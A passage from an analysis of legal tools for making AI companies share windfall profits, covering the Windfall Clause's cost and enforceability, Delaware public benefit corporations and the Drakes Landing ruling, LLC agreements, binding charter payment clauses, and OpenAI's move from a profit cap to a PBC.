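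OpenAI and Anthropic don't have profits like these, so it is better to estimate the clause's cost to them from what investors will pay for the companies. In October 2025, the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake of roughly a quarter implied that all of OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, and the Foundation's wealth has since grown by 28 percent. Suppose investors pay $500 billion purely for a small chance that a company will one day make $2 trillion a year. Signing the Windfall Clause would give up 9.5 percent of those profits, so shareholders would lose roughly 9.5 percent of the company's present value, or $47 billion, which is more than 70 times the 2019 estimate. If only a tenth of the value depends on that outcome, and the rest depends on profits too small to trigger a payment, signing still costs nearly $5 billion.

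Directors might be able to defend a cost of $5 billion if they had good evidence that signing would help the company recruit or prevent a harsher law. OpenAI and Anthropic also have more freedom than an ordinary company because they are public benefit corporations. But the claim that signing costs next to nothing is no longer true of the companies most likely to earn a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved, and that a company's signature is therefore some evidence that its directors do not expect a windfall soon.

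### Whether a court would enforce the promise

Courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift. A contract normally needs consideration, something of value that the other side gives in return. The distributor could provide it by agreeing to publicize the company's giving or to set up charitable programs. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats a pledge to charity as binding even without consideration. California and New York also require that somebody acted or held back from acting because of the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues think that creating the distributor would meet this requirement.

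English law matters too, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and companies around the world choose English law for their contracts. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's survey, finds little difficulty with consideration, because the distributor could make a small payment or the company could sign a deed, a formal document that binds the signer even if nobody gives anything in return. The directors' decision would be harder to challenge than in Delaware, since an English court would overrule them only if they acted in bad faith or if no reasonable director could have thought the promise good for the company.

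The promise would therefore probably be binding, but it is much less clear what a court would do if the company broke it. If the company has made $2 trillion and refuses to pay, the distributor can point to the accounts and the formula, and the court can order payment of $190 billion. But a company that wants to escape has good reason to act earlier. It might renounce the contract, or sell its AI in breach of it, when the windfall is still five years away and may never come.

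The usual remedy is damages, a sum that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. An English court can value a lost chance, but it awards nothing for a chance it considers "remote speculation". The distributor would have to persuade a judge that a company with no profits may soon earn more than 1 percent of world output. The company would deny this, and it would hold most of the evidence. If the company privately puts the chance at one in five and the judge puts it at one in a thousand, the distributor recovers a two-hundredth of what it has lost. The company then does better to break the contract and pay damages, which lawyers call efficient breach.

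The argument for signing makes this problem worse. Directors justify the Windfall Clause to shareholders by saying that a windfall is improbable, and the company's lawyers can later show board papers making that argument to the judge setting damages. The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, but a shareholder challenging the clause could then quote that statement as proof that the promise was expensive from the start.

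The distributor would rather have specific performance, a court order that makes the company do what it promised, because nobody would then have to estimate the size of a future windfall. English courts grant such orders only when damages are inadequate, and they tend to consider damages adequate for a promise to pay money. They also refuse them to anyone who gave no consideration, so if the company signs only a deed, its promise is binding but the distributor can't get specific performance. And they will not make a company break a contract with an innocent third party, such as a buyer who knew nothing of the Clause. Delaware's courts are more willing to order specific performance, and often give effect to a term agreeing in advance that damages would be inadequate. A promise to issue a special class of shares would make the order easier to get in either place, because the distributor couldn't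 buy those shares anywhere else.

The parties could also write the damages into the contract, as a sum known as liquidated damages, so that a judge would not need to forecast the company's profits. American courts enforce such a sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the harm. English courts strike it down as a penalty if it is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest. A charge of $50 billion for breaking a promise that would most likely have paid nothing would be easy to challenge under either test. The parties might do better to set a price for leaving, for example by allowing the company to sell its AI business if it gave the distributor a tenth of the proceeds. The English rule against penalties applies only to sums owed because of a breach, and a sale on these terms would not be a breach.

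They could also agree to let a panel of experts estimate the lost payments, and English courts rarely overturn such a panel's decisions. But the company would want skeptics on the panel, and the experts who seemed sensible when the parties signed might be poor judges of AI twenty years later.

*England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that the lack of good remedies could make the promise "practically unenforceable", and advises companies outside England not to choose English law for it. That is too pessimistic once a company has earned the windfall, because the sum it owes is then easy to calculate. The worry seems right for the years before the windfall, when the company has the most to gain by getting out of the promise for little money.

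### Ways to avoid paying

Some methods companies use to avoid tax would not let them escape a well-drafted contract. A company might assign its profits to a subsidiary, or to a new parent company that never signed, but the contract can bind the parent and count the whole group's profits. Relocating wouldn't help much either. American companies have often reduced their taxes by keeping profits abroad, but the contract can count profits wherever the company earns them. A company that reincorporates in another country also remains bound by its contracts. Moving assets beyond the court's reach would be a more serious problem, so the parties should choose a court whose judgments other countries enforce.

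A signatory could try to empty its accounts by paying shareholders before it paid the distributor, but the clause's formula and Delaware law both limit this threat. Such payouts can be large. NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in a single quarter, mostly by buying back shares. The formula uses profit before dividends, so the company would still owe the same amount. Delaware law also limits dividends to a company's surplus, which is what it has left after accounting for its debts, including any debt to the distributor.

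Pay is harder to deal with because it reduces profit. A company about to make $2 trillion could give its executives and staff $900 billion in bonuses, which would cut its payment to the distributor from $190 billion to $9.9 billion. Ordinary shareholders would object, since they would lose $900 billion to save $180 billion. The distributor's protection therefore depends on shareholders being able to vote out or sue the directors. O'Keefe thought it fairly likely that companies would be run for insiders in this way if shareholders lost that power.

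The most worrying way to avoid the clause is to sell the AI to a company that hasn't signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this wouldn't pay. The sale price counts as profit, so the distributor gets a share of it, and shareholders gain nothing unless the buyer pays more than the AI is worth. That argument holds if everyone knows what the AI is worth and the sale happens late. But suppose a company sells a promising research unit for $100 billion, years before it earns anything. The price is below 0.1 percent of world output, so the seller owes nothing on it, and the buyer owes nothing on the trillions that may follow. If the buyer pays with its own shares, and the seller passes them on to its shareholders, those shareholders keep a stake in the windfall while the distributor gets none of it.

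The distributor would probably have to prove bad faith to undo such a sale. American law implies a duty of good faith in every contract. English courts seldom do, and they have sometimes read even an explicit duty narrowly, so *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends adding specific prohibitions, such as a ban on transferring the company's technology without first notifying the distributor. A stricter contract would require any buyer to sign the Clause too. That would close most of the loophole, but it would lower the price of everything the company might want to sell, and investors would resist it.

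Even then, the company's researchers could leave and start a new company. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and if OpenAI had signed a Windfall Clause, it would not have bound them.

Finally, a company with trillions of dollars could fight enforcement of the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the signatory should agree to pay the distributor's legal fees, and even to share any AI that would give the signatory an advantage in court. They don't claim this would be enough against a company powerful enough to bribe or threaten officials, which would be hard to hold to any other law as well.

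### Whether a tax would do better

A legislature could avoid many of these difficulties with a tax, which needs no signature or consideration and doesn't require the government to prove what it has lost. A tax also applies to competitors alike, whereas a company that signs the clause may fall behind, because investors will prefer a company with similar prospects that hasn't promised away a tenth of its best outcome. O'Keefe and colleagues propose to reduce this disadvantage by paying the distributor in shares, with new investors ahead of it in line for the profits. But if new shares escape the burden, the company can keep issuing them until the distributor's portion is tiny. A tax would also give voters some control over how the money is spent, which they wouldn't have with a private distributor.

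The best argument for the Windfall Clause is that the money can help people in any country. Congress could tax an American AI company heavily and spend all the money on Americans, while a call-center worker in Manila who lost her job to the company's software got nothing. A distributor could send the money wherever it would do the most good. Persuading a few boards of directors is also easier than persuading a majority of legislators, particularly once the companies are rich enough to spend vast sums on lobbying. The companies could spend just as much fighting the contract, but one that has signed has to win in court to escape, whereas avoiding a windfall tax that doesn't yet exist only requires keeping it from passing.

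Some economists object to both methods because they discourage investment. If a project returns 20 percent before tax, and the company pays 25 percent of that return in tax and 50 percent under the Clause, it keeps a return of only 5 percent and may decide not to invest. But 50 percent is the Clause's top rate, which starts at $11 trillion of annual profit. At the 20 percent rate, the company keeps a return of 11 percent, which still discourages investment, but much less.

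Taxation and the Clause can also operate together. On a profit of $2 trillion, a company would owe $420 billion in federal tax at 21 percent, before deductions, plus the $190 billion under the Clause. If the distributor qualifies as a charity for tax purposes, the company can deduct about $170 billion of its payment, which saves it $36 billion in tax. American taxpayers would then bear nearly a fifth of the cost of the gift. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body could release a company from the Clause if a well-designed global tax replaced it, to avoid an excessive double burden.

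*The Windfall Clause* says that the clause is no substitute for taxation, but this is hard to reconcile with its argument that directors should sign partly to lower the risk of heavy taxes. If signing persuaded Congress not to add ten percentage points to the tax on a $2 trillion profit, the company would pay the distributor $190 billion to save $200 billion. The directors would have served their shareholders well, but the public as a whole would have received $10 billion less.

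## Changing what directors must serve

A Windfall Clause adds a debt but leaves the directors' duties unchanged. A company can instead change what its directors must serve. The two main ways to do this in Delaware are the PBC and the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners govern it mostly by private contract. Both raise the question of whether anyone can owe a fiduciary duty to humanity.

### Whether humanity can be a beneficiary

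Trust law gives one reason to doubt that directors can be bound to serve humanity. *Fiduciary Governance* (Miller and Gold, 2015) explains that a trust for people is invalid if nobody can tell who those people are. A trust of $1 million "for my friends" will usually fail for this reason. Humanity seems easier to identify, since everyone alive belongs to it, but it is unclear whether people not yet born belong too. If they do, a company could spend its whole windfall on research that pays off in 2150 and give nothing to anyone alive today.

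*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) describes a similar difficulty in deciding whose interests count under constituency statutes, the state laws that let directors consider people other than shareholders. Of the 32 such statutes in force at the end of 2019, 31 named employees and customers, 13 named society in general, and 14 had a catch-all for other groups or factors. When a company moves a factory, one town loses jobs and another gains them, and it is hard to say whether the directors should consider the second town's interests.

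A duty to humanity settles that question, because both towns count, but it also creates more conflicts of interest. Bebchuk and Tallarita point out that a profitable company that already pays enough to keep good workers could still raise wages by cutting its dividend, so its directors constantly have to choose between workers and shareholders. If the beneficiary is humanity, eight billion people have a claim on the same money, and directors can defend almost any use of it as good for somebody.

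Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two leading figures in the economic analysis of corporate law, argued in 1991 that a manager who must serve both shareholders and the community is answerable to neither. He can tell shareholders that profits fell because he was looking after the community, and he can tell the community that he closed a factory because of his duty to shareholders.

Bebchuk and Tallarita share this worry, although they want companies to treat workers and customers better. They would rather have legislatures require it, and they fear that executives will use vague commitments to fend off such laws. Their evidence includes a 2019 statement in which the heads of 181 large American companies committed to run their companies for the benefit of "all stakeholders". They asked 173 of the signatory companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer,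 47 said the chief executive had approved it without the board. Boards normally vote on major changes, so the chief executives probably didn't expect to change much. The president of the group behind the statement said that most signatories thought they already did so.

The survey shows how executives treat a pledge with no legal force. A legal duty might work better, but Bebchuk and Tallarita cite their own research with Kobi Kastiel, which found no difference between the choices of corporate leaders whom the law *allowed* to consider other groups and those whom it *required* to. That comparison probably rests on little evidence, because Connecticut seems to have been the only state with such a requirement, and it dropped the requirement in 2010. Their explanation is still plausible. Courts don't second-guess how directors weigh competing interests, so a requirement to weigh them leaves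 the outcome to the directors' discretion.

Williams (2024), in *The Harm in the Fiduciary Myth*, goes further and argues that fiduciary law breaks down whenever the beneficiaries are a "large, disparate, and widely dispersed" group. She applies this even to the shareholders of ordinary companies, which seems too strong. Shareholders disagree about a great deal, but courts can still stop a director from selling the company his own land at twice its value, because this is bad for all of them. A duty to humanity could likewise forbid directors to enrich themselves at the public's expense, though it can't easily determine whom they should help first.

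Giving directors a single clear goal also has drawbacks. Kovvali and Strine (2023) argue in *The Win-Win That Wasn't* that when companies are run for the stock price, investors can profit by shifting money and political power to themselves. As a former chief justice of Delaware, Strine knows how little the law now does to prevent this. If he and Kovvali are right, directors can be fully accountable to shareholders and still leave the public worse off.

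Charity law offers a way around the problem of the indefinite class. Miller and Gold distinguish fiduciaries who serve particular people, as a lawyer serves a client, from those who pursue a purpose. The trustees of a fund to relieve poverty in Ohio don't need a list of poor Ohioans, and the fund is valid even though money given to one family can't go to another. A duty to humanity makes legal sense if it is likewise a duty to pursue a purpose, in this case one that concerns everyone. The OpenAI Foundation's directors already have a duty of roughly this kind.

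A purpose constrains a fiduciary only as far as it rules things out. The trustees in Ohio would breach their duty by building an opera house, but directors whose purpose is to benefit humanity could build one, cure a disease or sell a cheap chatbot. They would clearly be in breach only if they kept the money for themselves or did something that benefited hardly anyone.

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent make the most ambitious case for duties to humanity in their 2016 book *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, and restate it in their 2018 article *The Internal Morality of International Law*. They argue that international law lets states hold power only on the condition that they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it. A policy is legitimate if it can be understood as done in the name of the people it affects. Health warnings on cigarette packets pass this test even though they limit tobacco companies'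 freedom of speech. Torture fails because nobody could torture a person on that person's behalf. States also owe something to outsiders, because international law divides the earth's surface among states, and if every state could turn refugees away, a refugee would be trespassing wherever she went.

Under this theory, a state can owe duties to people whose interests conflict, because it has to give "due regard" to each person's legitimate interests but doesn't have to satisfy all of them. Fox-Decent and Criddle note that states routinely have to balance duties to their own people against duties to foreigners.

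But their theory concerns states and other public authorities, and it is hard to extend to a company. They hold that a fiduciary relationship arises when one party has "entrusted power" over another's interests. A company whose AI runs hospitals and banks has power over many people, but it isn't obvious that those people entrusted it with anything. The test is also a minimum standard. It might forbid the company to use its AI to spy on its users, but it wouldn't stop the company from paying its profits to shareholders, just as it doesn't stop a state from having low taxes.

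Directors can owe a duty to the purpose of benefiting humanity, but that duty does little to determine what the company must do with its money. A narrower purpose, such as paying a tenth of the profits to the world's poorest people, would give a court far more to enforce.

### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) on August 1, 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). The form was a novelty at first. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* reports that by 2026, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs were publicly traded or planned to be.

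Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name one or more "specific" public benefits in its corporate charter. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on at least one category of people, entities, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. It can be economic, scientific or charitable, among other things. Founders can therefore choose a benefit as broad as Anthropic's, which refers to humanity, or one as narrow as giving money to a children's hospital. No court has said how specific the benefit must be.

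Section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the named benefit. Unlike an ordinary board, they must value other people's interests for their own sake. But the section doesn't assign weights to the three or rank them.

The balancing duty gives the public much less than it seems to. Under section 365(b), directors do not owe a duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. If a PBC names "the benefit of humanity" in its charter and then does nothing for humanity, no member of the public can claim that the directors breached a duty to her. So if the directors of OpenAI's PBC have a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, it must come from somewhere other than the PBC statute. Directors owe their fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, and only shareholders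 with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

Section 365(b) also protects directors from those shareholders. The law treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This writes a test close to the business judgment rule into statute. Even directors who fail to balance the interests are unlikely to pay damages personally, because under section 365(c) the failure doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

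Shareholders can check on the board through a report that section 366 requires at least every two years. In it, the board must set out its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about the company's progress, and its own assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and nobody outside the company has to verify the results. The company doesn't have to make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, a well-known PBC. He told Latsonas that the PBC form can slip into "greenwashing completely", partly because boards have so much leeway in how they "self-report".

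It is also now easy to become a PBC or to stop being one. Under the 2013 law, an ordinary corporation needed the approval of 90 percent of its shares to convert, and a PBC needed two-thirds to convert back. Delaware lowered the 90 percent to two-thirds in 2015. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still lists a section on "votes required" and on appraisal rights, which let shareholders who oppose a change demand a fair cash price for their shares. The legislature repealed those special rules in 2020, so conversion in either direction now follows the ordinary rule for amending a charter, which requires a majority of the voting shares unless the company's charter sets a higher bar.

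### What the first court ruling decided

For 13 years, hardly any Delaware decisions dealt with the duties of a PBC's directors. On July 29, 2026, the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) summarizes. The case concerned MPower Financing, which helps international students pay for university. In early 2025 it was about to fall below the minimum cash balance its lenders required. Two of those lenders offered about $28 million, along with the right to turn their existing loans into shares. Using that right would raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Three independent directors hired their own advisers, looked for better offers and accepted the deal. Other shareholders sued, claiming the directors should have searched harder for a better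 price.

In an ordinary company, *Revlon* would have required the directors to seek the best price because control was changing hands. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty, since they must balance price against other interests and so can't put it first. The board of an AI company that is a PBC could therefore probably accept $900 billion from a buyer who promised to fund public health over $1 trillion from a buyer who didn't.

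The court left open whether judges should still review such a sale more closely than everyday decisions. Under the possible test, which it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", a judge would ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside a range of reasonableness. The court didn't need to decide because the shareholders had conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest and had attacked only the price. To overcome the statutory protection by arguing that directors were uninformed, shareholders have to allege facts showing that the directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests.

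*Drakes Landing* shows that the balancing duty makes directors harder to sue, as Bebchuk and Tallarita would have predicted. MPower's board took an emergency loan that any struggling company might have taken, and the statute protected the board because shareholders had said too little about the students. The benefit to the public is less clear. The board hadn't turned down money for the students' sake, and the case doesn't show that a court would ever find that a board had given the public too little.

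### A $50 billion surplus

Suppose an AI company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its charter names "the benefit of humanity" as its public benefit, and investors value it at $3 trillion. After paying its bills, funding its research and setting aside money for new data centers, it has $50 billion left. One director proposes a dividend. Another proposes giving all the money to health programs in poor countries, enough to spend $50 on each of the world's poorest billion people.

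The board can lawfully choose the dividend. It would ask staff for a memorandum on how the money could benefit shareholders, people affected by the company, and humanity. It would then discuss the memorandum and record the discussion, as Greco and Guarnera (2026) advise boards in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. The directors could then decide that humanity already benefits from the company's cheap medical AI, and that a generous dividend will help the company raise money to build more of it. A shareholder who disagreed would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person would have approved the decision. That would be very difficult, since companies routinely pay dividends.

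The board can probably rely on the same memorandum to choose the donation too. In an ordinary company, a gift of half a year's profit would probably be unreasonable unless the directors could point to a concrete return. The PBC's directors don't have to claim that shareholders will get the money back, because they are also supposed to pursue the public benefit.

The donation's one legal risk is a claim of waste. In *Drakes Landing*, the court treated the "sound judgment" test as a question of waste, which requires that the company received essentially nothing in exchange. MPower had plainly received a loan, but a company that gives away $50 billion receives nothing in the usual sense, so a shareholder could argue that every large donation is waste. The argument should fail, because a PBC that spends money on its stated benefit gets something it exists to achieve, but no court has yet ruled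 on it. A donation would be at greater legal risk if it left the company unable to build its next model, or if the board made one every year until the shares were worth little.

The conflict-of-interest rules also favor the dividend. A director who owns 1 percent of the company would receive $500 million from the dividend but can still vote on it. Under section 365(c), owning shares does not by itself create a conflict over the balance unless it would in an ordinary company, where a dividend paid equally on every share normally doesn't. But a director who earns $200,000 a year from the charity that would receive the donation probably does have a conflict, so the board should have that director step aside.

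So the PBC form lets a board share the gains on a larger scale than an ordinary company's board can, but puts very little pressure on it to do so.

### The limited liability company

An LLC gives its founders much more freedom. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement that sets out who runs the company and who gets the money. Delaware's LLC statute allows that agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate the managers' fiduciary duties. The agreement can't remove the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing. Courts use that promise mainly to fill gaps in an agreement, but they won't use it to add a mission that the members left out.

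An LLC can therefore rank its goals, whereas the PBC statute tells directors to balance them. An operating agreement could require managers to put the mission ahead of profit whenever the two conflict, and give members no right to complain about lost profits. OpenAI's for-profit arm had an agreement like this before 2025. If such an agreement defined the mission as funding health care for the poor, and the managers had $50 billion to spare, they would breach it by paying the money to members while good health programs lacked funding. The agreement can also give enforceable rights to someone who didn't sign it, so a named charity could sue for its share.

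Some states, though not Delaware, offer the low-profit limited liability company, a version of the LLC designed for charitable work. Tyler (2012) observes that even this form seems to aggravate the problem of "two masters", because it combines charitable purposes with distributing profits. Choosing an LLC is therefore not enough, and the members also have to write down which purpose comes first.

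The same freedom can also work against the public. Members can write an agreement that removes every duty to the mission, or amend an existing one to do so if its terms allow. They don't have to publish the agreement, so outsiders may not know what it contains. Directors of a Delaware corporation owe duties of care and loyalty that the charter can't abolish, but an LLC's managers may owe neither.

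Growing companies tend to give up the LLC form for reasons that mostly have little to do with their missions, such as tax. By default, an LLC with several members pays no federal income tax, but its members owe tax on their shares of the profit even if they receive no cash. If an LLC makes $10 billion and reinvests all of it, a member with 1 percent has $100 million of taxable income and may owe up to $37 million. Foreign investors may have to file American tax returns, and university endowments and pension funds can owe tax on income that would otherwise be exempt. An LLC can avoid much of this by choosing to be taxed as a corporation, but it then loses the default tax treatment, which is one of the form's main attractions.

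Technology companies also prefer corporations because they recruit with stock options, and the kind with the best tax treatment is available only for shares in a corporation. An LLC can offer something similar, but it is harder to explain to an engineer who is comparing job offers. Public investors also prefer corporations because they can rely on a century of court decisions. Before buying into an LLC, they would have to read its agreement to find out whether the managers owed them anything. Altman appealed to this kind of simplicity in a May 2025 letter to employees, which Latsonas quotes, saying that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock."

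An AI company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars will therefore probably become a corporation eventually. If its founders want directors to have a stronger duty than balancing, they have to write the stronger duty into its charter.

### Charter wording that would require a payment

Easterbrook and Fischel warned against giving managers two masters, but they did not object to a company that announced an unusual purpose at the start. Rock (2023), in *Easterbrook and Fischel on Corporate Purpose*, recalls that they answered questions about the goal of the corporation with "Who cares?" They treated profit as a default that founders and investors could change by agreement. Their example was a newspaper company formed to publish a good paper first and make money second. Its first investors accepted those terms, and later ones paid a share price that reflected them, so nobody was cheated.

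The same reasoning supports a charter that commits an AI company to share its profits, provided that investors can see what they are agreeing to. Most existing mission statements are too vague for that. Suppose a company makes $150 billion before tax, and consider what four possible wordings would oblige it to pay:

| Charter wording | Payment required on $150 billion of profit |
|---|---|
| "to develop AI for the benefit of humanity" | None |
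| "to distribute the gains of AI widely" | Probably none, if the company sells cheap products to many people |
| "shall give a fair share of its profits to charity" | Something, but the board decides how much is fair |
| "shall pay 10 percent of its profits above $50 billion to" a named fund | $10 billion |

Only the last wording lets a judge calculate what the company owes. It contains a fixed share, a trigger and a named recipient, and without any one of these the board gets its discretion back. If the share is missing, the board can give a dollar. If the trigger is missing, it can decide that the time isn't right. If the recipient is missing, it can give the money to a foundation that its own executives control, or count free subscriptions to its own products as the gift. A fuller version might read:

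> If the Corporation's consolidated income before tax exceeds $50 billion in any fiscal year, the Corporation shall pay 10 percent of the excess to [the Recipient] within 120 days after the end of that year. The board may not reduce, defer or withhold this payment, except to the extent that the law forbids the Corporation to make it.

"Consolidated" includes subsidiaries' profits, and the deadline stops the board from promising to pay later. The exception at the end covers a company close to insolvency, whose creditors come first. The charter should also name a substitute in case the recipient closes or loses its charitable status. The founders might prefer to set the trigger as a share of world output, as the Windfall Clause does. Delaware allows a charter provision to depend on outside facts if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the provision.

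The PBC statute neither mentions nor forbids a compulsory payment of this kind. The general corporation law lets a charter include any provision for managing the business, or for limiting the powers of the company and its directors, that doesn't conflict with Delaware law. Section 141(a) also makes an exception for charter provisions, so a restriction that might be invalid in a side agreement is usually safer in the charter.

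The fixed payment seems compatible with the PBC statute, though Delaware has decided too few PBC cases to be certain. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance three interests, and a shareholder trying to escape the payment might argue that it leaves the directors nothing to balance. But Section 365 governs how directors manage the company and doesn't guarantee them a choice about every dollar. The founders and investors have already balanced the interests for one part of the profits, and the board still balances them in everything else it does, including deciding what to do with the other $140 billion.

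The clause's position in the charter could also matter. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to outsiders "by virtue of the public benefit provisions". If the payment were part of the sentence that names the public benefit, the company's lawyers could argue that it was only one more interest to weigh and that the recipient had no claim. The founders should put the payment in a separate article as an obligation of the company, and state that directors may not balance it against other interests. A board that refused to pay would then be violating the charter, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who violate the charter.

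An outside charity might still struggle to enforce the clause, since a charter mainly governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. The company could sign a matching contract with the charity, or issue it a special share with the right to the payment. A payment on that share would be a dividend, subject to Delaware's limits on what a company may pay its shareholders, but a company with $150 billion in profit would rarely reach those limits.

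The PBC statute also lets founders make the directors' general duty stricter by stating in the charter that a failure to balance the interests counts as disloyalty or bad faith. Directors would then be exposed to personal damages. This would give them a strong reason to comply, but it might also drive good candidates away, because no director can pay a $10 billion judgment. It seems wiser to make the company owe the money and let a court order it to pay. Requiring an annual public report with an independent auditor's calculation of the payment would cost little and let outsiders notice a missed payment within months.

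Founders who own all the shares can write such a clause into the first charter in an afternoon. If the company waits until it is worth $3 trillion, the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the shares must approve it. Shareholders would be giving up a tenth of the profits above the threshold. If those profits account for half of the company's value, approving the amendment would cost them about $150 billion.

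## A charity in control: OpenAI from profit cap to public benefit corporation

OpenAI capped its investors' profits in 2019, when the cap cost it almost nothing, and removed the cap in 2025, after investors had begun to take the prospect of enormous profits seriously. Its nonprofit parent received about a quarter of the company's shares in the 2025 change. A charity controlled the business throughout, so OpenAI's history is good evidence of how far charity law protects a promise to share profits once those profits look possible.

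### The nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. Its founders included Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman. They worried that Google, which answers to shareholders, would be the first to build AGI, according to an open letter from Not For Private Gain (April 2025). In a May 2015 email, Altman had suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the people building it would get startup-like pay if it worked. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors and, because it had no owners who could claim its profits, didn't need a rule about sharing them.

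By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, which was more than donors would give. They created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. OpenAI announced that the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and that anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. It negotiated each investor's cap separately. Fortune (2019) reported that the first round included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but not Microsoft.

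An investor who put in $10 million at the 100-fold cap could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the returns came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would take the $4 billion above the cap. If the share came to $900 million, the nonprofit would take nothing from it. TechCrunch said it could see why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only, and that was a fair worry, because very few investments return 100-fold.

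The cap turned out to be easier to reach than it looked. If an investor bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion and later funding rounds did not dilute its share, the investor would have reached the cap when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, the value Fortune (2025) gave in May 2025. Nobody outside the company can say whether a real investor reached it, because OpenAI has not published the terms.

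OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples as the risk fell, and the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* records a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now". In 2023, however, The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the 100-fold cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double about every four years. The $10 million investor's limit would pass $15 billion after 15 years, and OpenAI would have to grow faster than 20 percent a year for a long time before the nonprofit received anything from that investor.

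The cap was one part of an arrangement stricter than a PBC. Brockman said in 2019 that OpenAI had not become a PBC because it needed to "custom-write rules", including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. The operating agreement of OpenAI's LLC put the mission ahead of profit, which a PBC's balancing duty would not have done. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

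The nonprofit also wholly owned the company that managed the LLC, so its board ran the business directly rather than through a second board. Only a minority of its directors could hold financial stakes in the for-profit, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a follow-up letter in May that the board's direct control extended the reach of the attorneys general to the business, because they supervise the directors of nonprofits.

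Altman also told Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology but not to AGI. If OpenAI had built AGI under those terms, the nonprofit could have offered it cheaply to everyone or handed it to a public body. Either might have been worth more to the public than any payment under the cap.

### The restructuring plans

The nonprofit's board used its control in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end that control by turning the LLC into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of its shares and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

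Not For Private Gain's April letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. Ten former OpenAI employees signed it, along with three Nobel laureates, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories argued that the nonprofit could not sell control of OpenAI at any price, because a charity may use its assets only for its own purpose, and controlling a leading AI developer serves that purpose in a way that spending the proceeds on hospitals would not. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for the safe use of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

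Their main Delaware authority was *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), under which the people in control of a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about the Milton Hershey School Trust, which wanted to sell its controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and the court found that even a premium price for control would be inadequate. OpenAI's nonprofit arguably had a stronger reason to keep control than the trust, because the trust existed to run a school and had no mission to influence chocolate making.

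Under OpenAI's revised plan of May 5, 2025, the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, but the profit caps would end. Not For Private Gain replied that choosing a PBC's directors gives the nonprofit much less control than managing an LLC. Directors appointed by the nonprofit would still have to balance profit against the mission. If the nonprofit fired them for favoring profit, their replacements would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice.

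OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general later that month that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". The advocacy group Public Citizen disagreed, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI as a whole had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. The group urged both attorneys general to reject a later version that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

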